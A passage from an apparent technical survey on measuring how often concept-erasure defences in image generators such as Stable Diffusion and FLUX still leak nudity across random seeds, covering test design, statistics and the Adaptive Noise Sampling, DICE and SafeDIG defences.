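Shared seeds are most useful when the two versions differ only in the defence. The benefit is less certain for two unrelated models, which may not turn the same noise into similar pictures. Their noise arrays may even have different shapes. For example, Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses four latent channels, while Stable Diffusion 3 uses 16.

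Image size causes a similar problem. Version 1.4 starts from an array of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, and 4 × 96 × 96 for one of 768 by 768. The same seed may produce the same stream of numbers, but the software puts most of them in different positions. The two pictures have no more in common than pictures from two different seeds.

The same seed can also give different noise on a CPU and a GPU, or after a software update. A tester can avoid this by generating the initial noise once and saving it. If the sampler adds noise at later steps, that noise must match too. Even then, small rounding differences between GPUs can change a picture, perhaps enough to flip a borderline label.

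### Stopping a test early

Many tests generate more images than they need. If a prompt must pass on all 299 seeds and leaks on the fourth, the remaining 295 can't change the verdict. Stopping at the first leak takes about ten images on average for a prompt that leaks on 10% of seeds.

The results of such a test can't be used as ordinary leak rates, though. A prompt that leaks on its first seed would get an estimate of 100%. If the true probability is 10%, dividing one leak by the number of images gives about 26% on average. The estimators for any-of-$k$ rates also assume the tester fixed the number of seeds in advance.

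If a tester computes an ordinary 95% bound after every image and stops as soon as the result looks good, the error rate will be higher than 5%, because each check is another chance to stop on a lucky streak. Sequential tests correct for these repeated checks.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024) applied sequential testing to image generators in *ProTIP*. They measured how often small random spelling mistakes in a prompt change the resulting pictures, but did not test safety.

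For each misspelled prompt, they used CLIP to compare how well its images and those from the correct prompt matched the correct text. They generated up to five rounds of images and could stop after any round if the difference was already clear or a clear difference had become very unlikely. In one example on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 347 of 400 misspellings made no significant difference, and 246 of those needed only the first round.

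A second sequential test decided how many misspellings to try. If a share $\hat\mu$ of the first $n$ misspellings made no difference, the true share lies within $\varepsilon$ of $\hat\mu$ with confidence $1-\sigma$, where

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{0.6\,\log(\log_{1.1}n+1)+\tfrac{1}{1.8}\log(24/\sigma)}{n}}$$

This margin is wider than the standard one for a fixed $n$ (Hoeffding's inequality), but it stays valid no matter how often the tester checks the results. The tester can therefore stop as soon as $\hat\mu-\varepsilon$ reaches the target.

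Zhang and colleagues report that one prompt reached a target of 80% after 70 to 100 misspellings. Those counts are too low for the formula if its logarithms are natural, as is usual for such bounds. Even if no misspelling made a difference, the test would need 146 of them at 95% confidence and more than 100 at any confidence level. Base-10 logarithms would give numbers close to the published ones, but the margins would then be too narrow for the stated guarantee.

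The formula is also a poor choice for rare leaks because its margin is as wide for them as for common ones. Bounding $p$ below 1% would take about 63,000 clean seeds. A tester can get the same bound from 299 clean seeds by fixing that number in advance and stopping at the first leak.

### A plan for 10,000 images

Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 images to test an erased model. The developer wants to know the average leak rate, the effect of the erasure and the any-of-20 rate, and also has eight prompts that users have already complained about. One way to divide the budget is as follows:

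| Part of the test | Images | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random prompts, two seeds each, with erasure | 2,000 | Average leak rate |
| The same prompts and seeds, without erasure | 2,000 | Effect of the erasure |
| 18 more seeds for 200 of those prompts, with erasure | 3,600 | Any-of-20 rate |
| The eight reported prompts, up to 299 seeds each, with erasure | 2,392 | Bound on each prompt's leak probability |

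If the model behaves like ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the margin on the average leak rate is about ±1.8 points. The two seeds per prompt also give an estimate of the correlation. If $D$ is the share of prompts whose two outcomes differ, then

$$\rho\approx1-\frac{D}{2m(1-m)}$$

The developer must pick the 200 prompts for the any-of-20 rate at random before looking at the results, because choosing prompts that have already leaked would push the rate up. If the rate is near 41%, the margin of error is about ±6.8 points, which may be too wide to separate two similar defences.

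If a reported prompt gives 299 clean images, its leak probability is below 1% at 95% confidence. For all eight prompts to be below the bound at once, with the same confidence, the bound is about 1.7%. If a prompt leaks early, the developer can stop testing it and use the remaining images to add random prompts to the any-of-20 test.

Spending the whole budget on 500 prompts with 20 seeds each would narrow the margin on the any-of-20 rate to ±4.3 points and give a margin of about ±2.0 points on the average rate. However, this would leave no budget for a comparison with the original model, and the upper bound on the unsafe rate would be 13.9% even for a prompt that produced no unsafe images. This design makes more sense if the any-of-20 rate is the main concern.

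These margins account only for variation from the choice of prompts and seeds. Detector errors need the corrections described earlier, and the results apply only to users whose prompts resemble those in the test.

### What a report should state

*Decoupled Safety Control* gives many of the details that another researcher would need to repeat its nudity test, including the prompt sources, the DDPM sampler, the 50 steps and the NudeNet threshold of 0.6. It also includes the checklist of the NeurIPS conference, which asks authors to state what kind of variability their error bars capture. For a test over several seeds, a report should state:

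- the prompts or their source, and how the tester selected them
- the number of seeds per prompt, their values, and whether different prompts or defences share them
- the value of $k$ for every any-of-$k$ rate
- the model version and, if the defence involves training, the number of trained copies and their training seeds
- the sampler, number of steps, guidance scale and image size
- the software and hardware that generated the noise
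- the detector, its version and threshold, and any categories or body parts that count as unsafe
- whether the margins of error cover the choice of prompts, the seeds, the training or some combination of these
- the number of prompts that leaked on exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on up to $K$ seeds.

The per-prompt counts fit on one line of a table. For a test with 20 seeds, they are 21 numbers, giving how many prompts leaked 0 times, once, and so on up to 20. A reader can use them to calculate the leak rates and the within-prompt correlation and to run a bootstrap by prompt. Comparing two defences on the same noise requires the label of every image, but 4,000 labels still fit in a small file.

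## Defences built to hold across seeds

Three recent defences have been tested with several seeds per prompt. Adaptive Noise Sampling changes which initial noise an erasure method trains on, and is the only one of the three designed to make erasure hold across seeds. DICE adapts erasure to few-step models. SafeDIG edits the model's internal activations during image generation and leaves its weights unchanged.

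### Adaptive Noise Sampling

Komaei Koma and colleagues designed this method as an add-on for erasure methods that involve training. Those methods normally draw their training noise from the Gaussian distribution $\mathcal{N}(x;0,I)$. Adaptive Noise Sampling instead favours noise that still produces the concept. Let $A(x,c)$ be a classifier's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the picture made from noise $x$ and training prompt $c$ shows the concept. The target is the tilted distribution

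$$U(x\mid c)=\frac{A(x,c)\,\mathcal{N}(x;0,I)}{Z(c)},\qquad Z(c)=\int A(x,c)\,\mathcal{N}(x;0,I)\,dx$$

Here $Z(c)$ is the average confidence over random noise. If 5% of noise arrays score 1 and the rest score 0, then $Z$ is 0.05 and the tilted distribution contains only the leaking 5%.

Sampling from $U$ directly is impractical, because $A$ is unknown until the model has made the picture, and it changes as training changes the model. Importance sampling avoids the problem by drawing ordinary Gaussian noise and weighting the results. If $\ell(x)$ is the erasure loss for a picture made from $x$, then

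$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim U}[\ell(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{N}}\left[\frac{A(x,c)}{Z(c)}\,\ell(x)\right]$$

The weight is the ratio of the two densities, in which the Gaussian cancels. Each training update then has five steps:

1. Draw 20 noise arrays and generate a picture from each with the current model.
2. Score every picture with a frozen classifier, which is NudeNet for nudity. Call the scores $a_1,\dots,a_{20}$ and their mean $\hat Z$.
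3. Give each picture the weight $w_i=a_i/(\hat Z+\gamma)$, where $\gamma=0.0001$ prevents division by zero.
4. Keep the four pictures with the largest weights.
5. Add fresh noise to those four, compute the usual erasure loss for each, multiply it by $w_i/20$ and update the model.

For example, suppose the method keeps two pictures from a batch of five, and the five scores are 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0. The mean score is 0.3, so the weights are about 3.0, 1.67, 0.33, 0 and 0. After division by five, the top two pictures count for 0.60 and 0.33 of the update. With equal weights, every picture would count for 0.20, including the two that don't show the concept.

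The difference is largest when leaks are rare. If one picture in 20 scores 0.9 and the others score 0, that picture's weight is almost 20, so it accounts for nearly the whole update instead of a twentieth.

The mean of 20 scores is a rough estimate of $Z$, with a standard error of up to 0.11. But the same mean divides every weight in the batch, so an error in it scales the update without changing its direction.

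The search becomes less effective as leaks become rarer. If 5% of seeds leak, a batch of 20 has a 64% chance of containing at least one that does. If 0.5% leak, the chance is about 10%, so most batches contain no leaking seed to train the model on.

### Results over 20 seeds

Komaei Koma and colleagues added the method to four erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and repeated their test with 200 nudity prompts and 20 seeds. The table gives results without and with the add-on. The any-of-20 rates are estimates calculated from the leak and re-emergence rates, assuming that the prompts' leak probabilities follow a beta distribution.

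| Erasure method | Leaks in 4,000 images | Re-emergence rate | Estimated any-of-20 rate | Leak rate found by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 510 → 201 | 7% → 2% | 41% → 14% | 24.0% → 2.8% |
| ACE | 491 → 60 | 4% → 0.5% | 27% → 4% | 24.6% → 1.2% |
| EAP | 1,142 → 638 | 25% → 10% | 95% → 55% | 37.0% → 18.6% |
| RECELER | 693 → 326 | 12% → 6% | 64% → 41% | 33.0% → 21.8% |

The number of leaks fell by 61% on average and the re-emergence rate by 67%. These reductions are too large to come from the choice of prompts. ESD's leak rate, for example, fell by 7.7 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 4 points even if the two results are treated as independent.

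For ESD, ACE and EAP, the add-on reduces the estimated share of prompts that leak on at least one of 20 seeds by about the same percentage as it reduces the number of leaks. It therefore seems to make many prompts safe on all 20 seeds. For RECELER, it reduces leaks by 53% but leaking prompts by only about 36%.

The estimates depend on the beta assumption and on rounded re-emergence rates. Without the assumption, ESD's any-of-20 rate could be from 24% to 78% before the add-on and from 8% to 35% after it. ACE's ranges, 17% to 60% before and 2% to 10% after, don't overlap, so ACE very probably leaks on fewer prompts with the add-on.

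The improvement for ESD and ACE was even larger by the annotators' count than by that of the detector, Open-NSFW2, but the improvement for RECELER was smaller. With the add-on, the annotators still found nudity in 21.8% of RECELER's images, while the detector flagged 8.2%. The annotators found nudity more often in RECELER's images than in EAP's when both used the add-on, although the detector flagged RECELER's half as often.

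The improvement was usually smaller on newer models:

| Model and erasure method | Leaks in 4,000 images | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, ESD | 673 → 250 | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, EAP | 1,413 → 985 | 30% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, DUO | 1,245 → 938 | 25% |
| FLUX.1 Dev, EraseAnything | 1,002 → 703 | 30% |

On FLUX.1 Dev, nearly 18% of images still leaked. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a transformer instead of the older U-Net, but the erasure methods also differed, so the results don't show which change made the add-on less effective.

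### Costs and limits

Training takes longer with the add-on, even though it needs fewer updates. ACE's training time rises from 4 hours 40 minutes to 7 hours 20 minutes on one A100 graphics processor. Generating and scoring 20 candidates takes 44 seconds per update, or more than six hours over ACE's 500 updates. ESD and RECELER also take over 50% longer, and EAP takes 26% longer. Peak memory use stays about the same.

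A smaller search is much faster. With four candidates, generating and scoring them takes 9 seconds per update, and training on only the highest-scoring one still reduced ACE's leaks from 491 to 119. If 500 updates are also enough for this version, training would probably take less time than it does for standard ACE.

The add-on's effect on image quality varies by defence. With it, images matched harmless prompts slightly better for ESD, ACE and RECELER and slightly worse for EAP. FID improved for ESD and RECELER but worsened from 18.5 to 19.0 for ACE and from 16.7 to 17.8 for EAP.

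Object erasure became slightly worse for three of the four methods. Averaged over ten objects, the share of images that still showed the erased object rose from 0.1% to 0.7% for RECELER, from 1.0% to 1.3% for ACE and from 0.0% to 1.1% for EAP. It fell from 1.2% to 1.0% for ESD. But all four models drew the other objects more recognisably. The improvement was clearest for RECELER, whose accuracy on those objects rose from 72.5% to 79.9%.

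A small average failure rate can matter over many seeds. After RECELER erased churches, 2 of 500 images still showed one, and with the add-on 22 did. If all 500 images came from one prompt, the chance of seeing at least one church in 20 seeds would be about 8% without the add-on and 60% with it.

The published results for art styles need checking. For EAP, ESD and RECELER, the add-on appears to improve how well the model keeps other styles and subjects, but for each method and measure, the gain differs by at most 0.05 percentage points across all ten erased styles. With ESD, for example, accuracy on other styles rises by 2.51 points for nine of the erased styles and by 2.55 for the tenth. Separate measurements would normally vary much more. This doesn't directly affect the nudity results, but it makes independent replication more valuable.

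The method also depends on its classifier, but replacing NudeNet with CLIP changed the nudity results only a little. ESD's leaks rose from 201 to 210 and ACE's from 60 to 78. Komaei Koma and colleagues also weakened the signal by adding noise to the pictures before NudeNet scored them. At the strongest noise level, NudeNet's average confidence fell from 0.77 to 0.25 and ACE's leaks rose to 254, still about half of standard ACE's 491.

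That experiment weakened the classifier in general, but a specific blind spot could be worse. If the classifier never detects nudity in oil paintings, every such picture gets a weight near zero and contributes almost nothing to training. Standard training would have used at least some of them. Such a blind spot might explain why annotators found so much nudity in RECELER's images, though nobody has tested this.

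Finally, the method comes with no worst-case guarantee.

### DICE for few-step models

Ziv and Sharif developed DICE (Distillation-Integrated Concept Erasure) because existing erasure methods worked less well on few-step models. They trace part of the problem to the direction in which erasure pushes the model. For a noisy array $z$, this direction comes from the difference between two predicted velocities, one for the concept's prompt $c$ and one for an empty prompt:

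$$\delta=v(z,c)-v(z,\varnothing)$$

ESD trains the model to move against $\delta$. The cosine similarity (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) between $\delta$ in FLUX Schnell and $\delta$ in FLUX Dev is 0.07, and Schnell's is two to five times as long. For SD3.5 Turbo and its teacher, the similarity is 0.30. The distortion is worst near the start of sampling, when the array is mostly noise.

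Ziv and Sharif suspect it arises because few-step training builds guidance into the weights. Raising the guidance scale on FLUX Dev from 1.0 to 3.5 makes $\delta$ 3.6 times as long, which is consistent with this explanation. But length alone can't explain the weak erasure, because when they trained EraseAnything with the scale lowered to 1, which shortens $\delta$, the leak rate rose from 8.2% to 13.8% on FLUX Dev and from 16.3% to 26.3% on FLUX SCFM.

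DICE keeps the ESD loss and adds two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DICE}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}+\lambda_2\,\|v_\theta(z,c,t)-v_{\theta^*}(z,c,t)\|_2^2$$

The attention term, borrowed from EraseAnything, reduces how much the concept's word influences the rest of the network. The last term keeps the edited model (weights $\theta$) close to the few-step model before erasure (weights $\theta^*$). It is zero at the start of training and grows only as the model changes. The more common choice, repeating the original flow-matching training, would change a few-step model's weights from the first update.

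As the formula stands, the last term uses the same concept prompt as the ESD loss, so it also limits the strength of the erasure. Without the attention term, the ideal prediction would be

$$v_{\theta^*}(z,c,t)-\frac{1+\eta}{1+\lambda_2}\,\delta$$

where $\eta$ is the strength of ESD's push away from the concept. DICE uses $\eta=1$. If $\lambda_2$ were also 1, the model would treat the concept's prompt like an empty one.

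DICE also changes how the training arrays are made. ESD takes them from partway through a run of the model, so they are mostly noise in a four-step model and pure noise in a one-step model. DICE instead generates a finished picture of the concept with the unedited model and mixes it with fresh Gaussian noise along the same straight line as in flow-model training. It draws the noise level $\sigma$ uniformly between 0 and 1, so training covers the whole path from noise to picture.

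The unedited model generates DICE's training pictures, so the concept appears just as often in the last update as in the first. This may also help with the shortage of useful updates that Adaptive Noise Sampling addresses, though Ziv and Sharif don't give it as a reason for the design or test it separately.

Training takes 100 updates, or about five minutes on one H100 graphics processor.

### DICE over five seeds

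For each model, the table compares DICE with the earlier method that had the lowest image-level leak rate. The results come from the same five-seed nudity test as before, with NudeNet as the detector. HPSv2 predicts how much people would like pictures made from harmless prompts, and higher scores are better.

| Model | Defence | Image-level rate | Any-of-5 rate | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Turbo | None | 32.3% | 58.7% | 0.2874 |
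| SD3.5 Turbo | ESD | 15.0% | 37.0% | 0.2845 |
| SD3.5 Turbo | DICE | 3.2% | 12.3% | 0.2830 |
| FLUX Schnell | None | 23.5% | 51.9% | 0.2909 |
| FLUX Schnell | EraseAnything | 16.1% | 41.5% | 0.2889 |
| FLUX Schnell | DICE | 4.6% | 17.0% | 0.2887 |
| FLUX SCFM | None | 32.8% | 63.9% | 0.2781 |
| FLUX SCFM | ESD | 8.4% | 25.9% | 0.2784 |
| FLUX SCFM | DICE | 5.3% | 18.9% | 0.2774 |

DICE has the lowest leak rates on all three models. On FLUX Schnell, it leaks on 4.6% of images, compared with at least 16.1% for every earlier method in the test. It reduces image quality only slightly at four steps. With one step, SD3.5 Turbo's HPSv2 score drops more, from 0.2551 to 0.2425.

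Part of the advantage disappears over five seeds. DICE cuts the image-level rate by 90% on SD3.5 Turbo and 81% on FLUX Schnell, but it cuts the any-of-5 rate by 79% and 67%. A beta distribution fitted to these rates would put the any-of-20 rate at roughly 28% on Turbo and 37% on Schnell, compared with 75% and 72% without a defence. As with the earlier extrapolations from five seeds, the true values could be quite different.

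DICE appears less effective when measured with the Stable Diffusion safety checker. On FLUX Schnell, the checker flags 26.9% of DICE's images, and 56.8% of prompts produce at least one flagged image over five seeds, down from 56.2% and 80.2% without a defence. On SD3.5 Turbo, 75.3% of prompts still produce at least one flagged image, compared with 86.7% without a defence. On FLUX SCFM, the checker flags fewer of DICE's images than ESD's (42.2% against 46.3%), but slightly more prompts produce a flagged image with DICE (75.9% against 74.0%).

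On the milder I2P prompts, NudeNet's any-of-5 rate for FLUX Schnell fell from 11.3% to 4.5%. For SD3.5 Turbo it fell from 10.6% to 4.4%, but the safety checker's rate barely changed, from 27.9% to 27.5%. On FLUX SCFM, ESD did slightly better than DICE on I2P according to both detectors.

DICE also performed best on violent prompts. On SD3.5 Turbo, it lowered the share of images that Q16 flagged from 56.4% to 22.2%, and the any-of-5 rate from 74.8% to 48.2%. The best earlier method, EraseAnything, reached 43.2% and 66.4%.

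Ziv and Sharif also tested DICE with each of its main changes removed in turn. Replacing the term that keeps the model close to its original version with flow-matching training raised the leak rate on SD3.5 Turbo from 3.2% to 12.5%. Taking the training arrays from the model's own sampling runs, as ESD does, lowered the rate slightly to 2.7%, but the HPSv2 score dropped from 0.2830 to 0.2652 and the pictures were visibly worse. On that model, DICE's way of making training arrays protects image quality more than it prevents leaks.

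### SafeDIG and steering during generation

SafeDIG, by Xue and colleagues, works on diffusion transformers, the type of network in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. It edits activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Activations depend on both the prompt and the noise, so the edit can differ from seed to seed.

The main tool is a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder $E$ turns an activation $a$ into a longer code $z$ that consists mostly of zeros, and its decoder $D$ rebuilds the activation from the code. Training minimises

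$$\|a-D(E(a))\|_2^2+\lambda\|E(a)\|_1$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards entries that are zero. Ideally, each non-zero entry then represents one recognisable feature. Some of these features are harmful.

Xue and colleagues pair each harmful prompt with a safe rewrite that keeps the scene and style, and train the autoencoder on the difference between the two activations. They first train it on six of I2P's seven categories. They then freeze the encoder and adapt only the decoder to the seventh, sexual content, using at most a few hundred examples. A scoring rule chooses where in the network to apply the edit, which can take one of two forms:

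$$\text{Blend: }a'=(1-\beta)\,a+\beta\,\hat a\qquad\qquad\text{Repel: }a'=a-\gamma\,(\hat a_{\text{harm}}-a)$$

Blend moves the activation towards the decoder's version, $\hat a$, covering a fifth of the distance when $\beta=0.2$. Repel moves the activation away from $\hat a_{\text{harm}}$, which the decoder builds from the harmful features only, with strength $\gamma$. The autoencoder learns from differences between activations but edits single activations, so it is hard to say exactly what its features represent. Xue and colleagues describe the difference as an empirical signal, not a perfectly isolated "safety vector".

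### Image-level and any-of-10 rates on I2P

The results below come from the ten-seed I2P test described in the metrics chapter. SAeUron also uses sparse autoencoders, and EraseDiff is an erasure method that retrains the weights.

| Defence | FLUX.1 Dev, images | FLUX.1 Dev, any-of-10 | SD3.5 Large, images | SD3.5 Large, any-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 54.0% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| SAFREE | 30.1% | 61.3% | 36.8% | 67.0% |
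| SAeUron | 21.0% | 57.3% | 39.6% | 84.1% |
| EraseDiff | 23.7% | 53.8% | 45.1% | 75.3% |
| ESD | 23.1% | 58.5% | 35.9% | 64.8% |
| SafeDIG | 11.5% | 38.0% | 25.7% | 55.4% |

SafeDIG has the lowest rates in every column, but its advantage shrinks when prompts are judged over ten seeds. On FLUX.1 Dev, it removes 53% of the unsafe images but makes only 30% of the leaking prompts safe. On SD3.5 Large, the figures are 44% and 29%. SAeUron and ESD both lower the image-level rate on FLUX.1 Dev but raise the any-of-10 rate, and SAeUron does the same on SD3.5 Large.

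Tests of SafeDIG's parts on FLUX.1 Dev suggest that steering is not the main reason why fewer prompts leak:

| Version | Image-level rate | Any-of-10 rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 24.7% | 54.0% |
| Steering in the middle of the network only | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| Routing only | 16.9% | 46.5% |
| Full SafeDIG | 11.5% | 38.0% |

Steering alone reduces the number of unsafe images by about a quarter but does not change the any-of-10 rate. "Routing" without steering lowers both. This is odd if routing only chooses where to apply an edit, because without an edit the images should stay the same. A rule mentioned in an appendix may explain the result. It allows, "detoxes" or drops a prompt according to the prompt's similarity to a list of unsafe concepts. If the tested version included this rule, part of SafeDIG acts as a prompt filter, which makes the same decision for every seed and so would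 naturally lower the any-of-10 rate more than steering does.

Two details of the test also complicate the results. The appendix gives two image sizes for SD3.5 Large, 512 by 512 pixels in one place and 256 by 256 in another. If the images with and without SafeDIG had different sizes, the comparison would mix the effects of the defence and the image size. Neighbouring prompts also share nine of their ten seeds, because prompt number $i$ uses ten consecutive seeds starting at $42+i$. The 47,030 images therefore come from only about 4,700 different seeds, though this is probably enough to prevent any one seed from distorting the averages.

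### Comparing the three defences

Adaptive Noise Sampling and DICE need access to the model's weights, but they finish before anyone uses the model and so add no time to each image. SafeDIG must run its autoencoder during generation, though a developer can adjust the defence's strength or switch it off without retraining the model.

The defences also differ in how well their gains last as the number of seeds grows. Both DICE and SafeDIG protect a smaller share of prompts than of images, and the difference is larger for SafeDIG. But SafeDIG's test used ten seeds and DICE's used five, so this doesn't prove that DICE is more robust. The estimates suggest that Adaptive Noise Sampling keeps its gain over standard ACE or ESD up to 20 seeds, but only the unpublished per-prompt counts could confirm this.

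The headline results come from very different tests:

| Defence | Model | Prompts | Detector | Image-level rate | Any-of-$k$ rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE with Adaptive Noise Sampling | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Six-CD, nudity | Open-NSFW2 | 1.5% | about 4% at $k=20$ (estimate) |
| DICE | FLUX Schnell | NSFW-56k, nudity | NudeNet | 4.6% | 17.0% at $k=5$ |
| SafeDIG | FLUX.1 Dev | I2P, seven categories | Q16 or NudeNet | 11.5% | 38.0% at $k=10$ |

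The table does not give a reliable ranking of the defences, because results depend heavily on the test. ESD, which appears in all three papers, leaked on 12.75% of images in the Stable Diffusion 1.4 test. On FLUX Dev, it leaked on 5.7% of images in the test by Ziv and Sharif and on 23.1%, about four times the rate, in the test by Xue and colleagues. Those two tests used different prompts, detectors and image sizes, and trained ESD differently. Relative reductions also varied widely, with ESD removing 78% of the unsafe images in one of the FLUX Dev tests and 7% in the other.

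In tests with prompts found by deliberate search, Adaptive Noise Sampling and DICE both reduced leakage, but many of those prompts still succeeded.

A developer could also combine the defences. Adaptive Noise Sampling spends most of its time generating candidate pictures. A four-step model can do this much faster than a 50-step one, so the method might suit the models that DICE targets. SafeDIG could run on top of either. It is unknown whether the gains would add up, because two defences that fail on the same prompts and seeds would protect little better than one.
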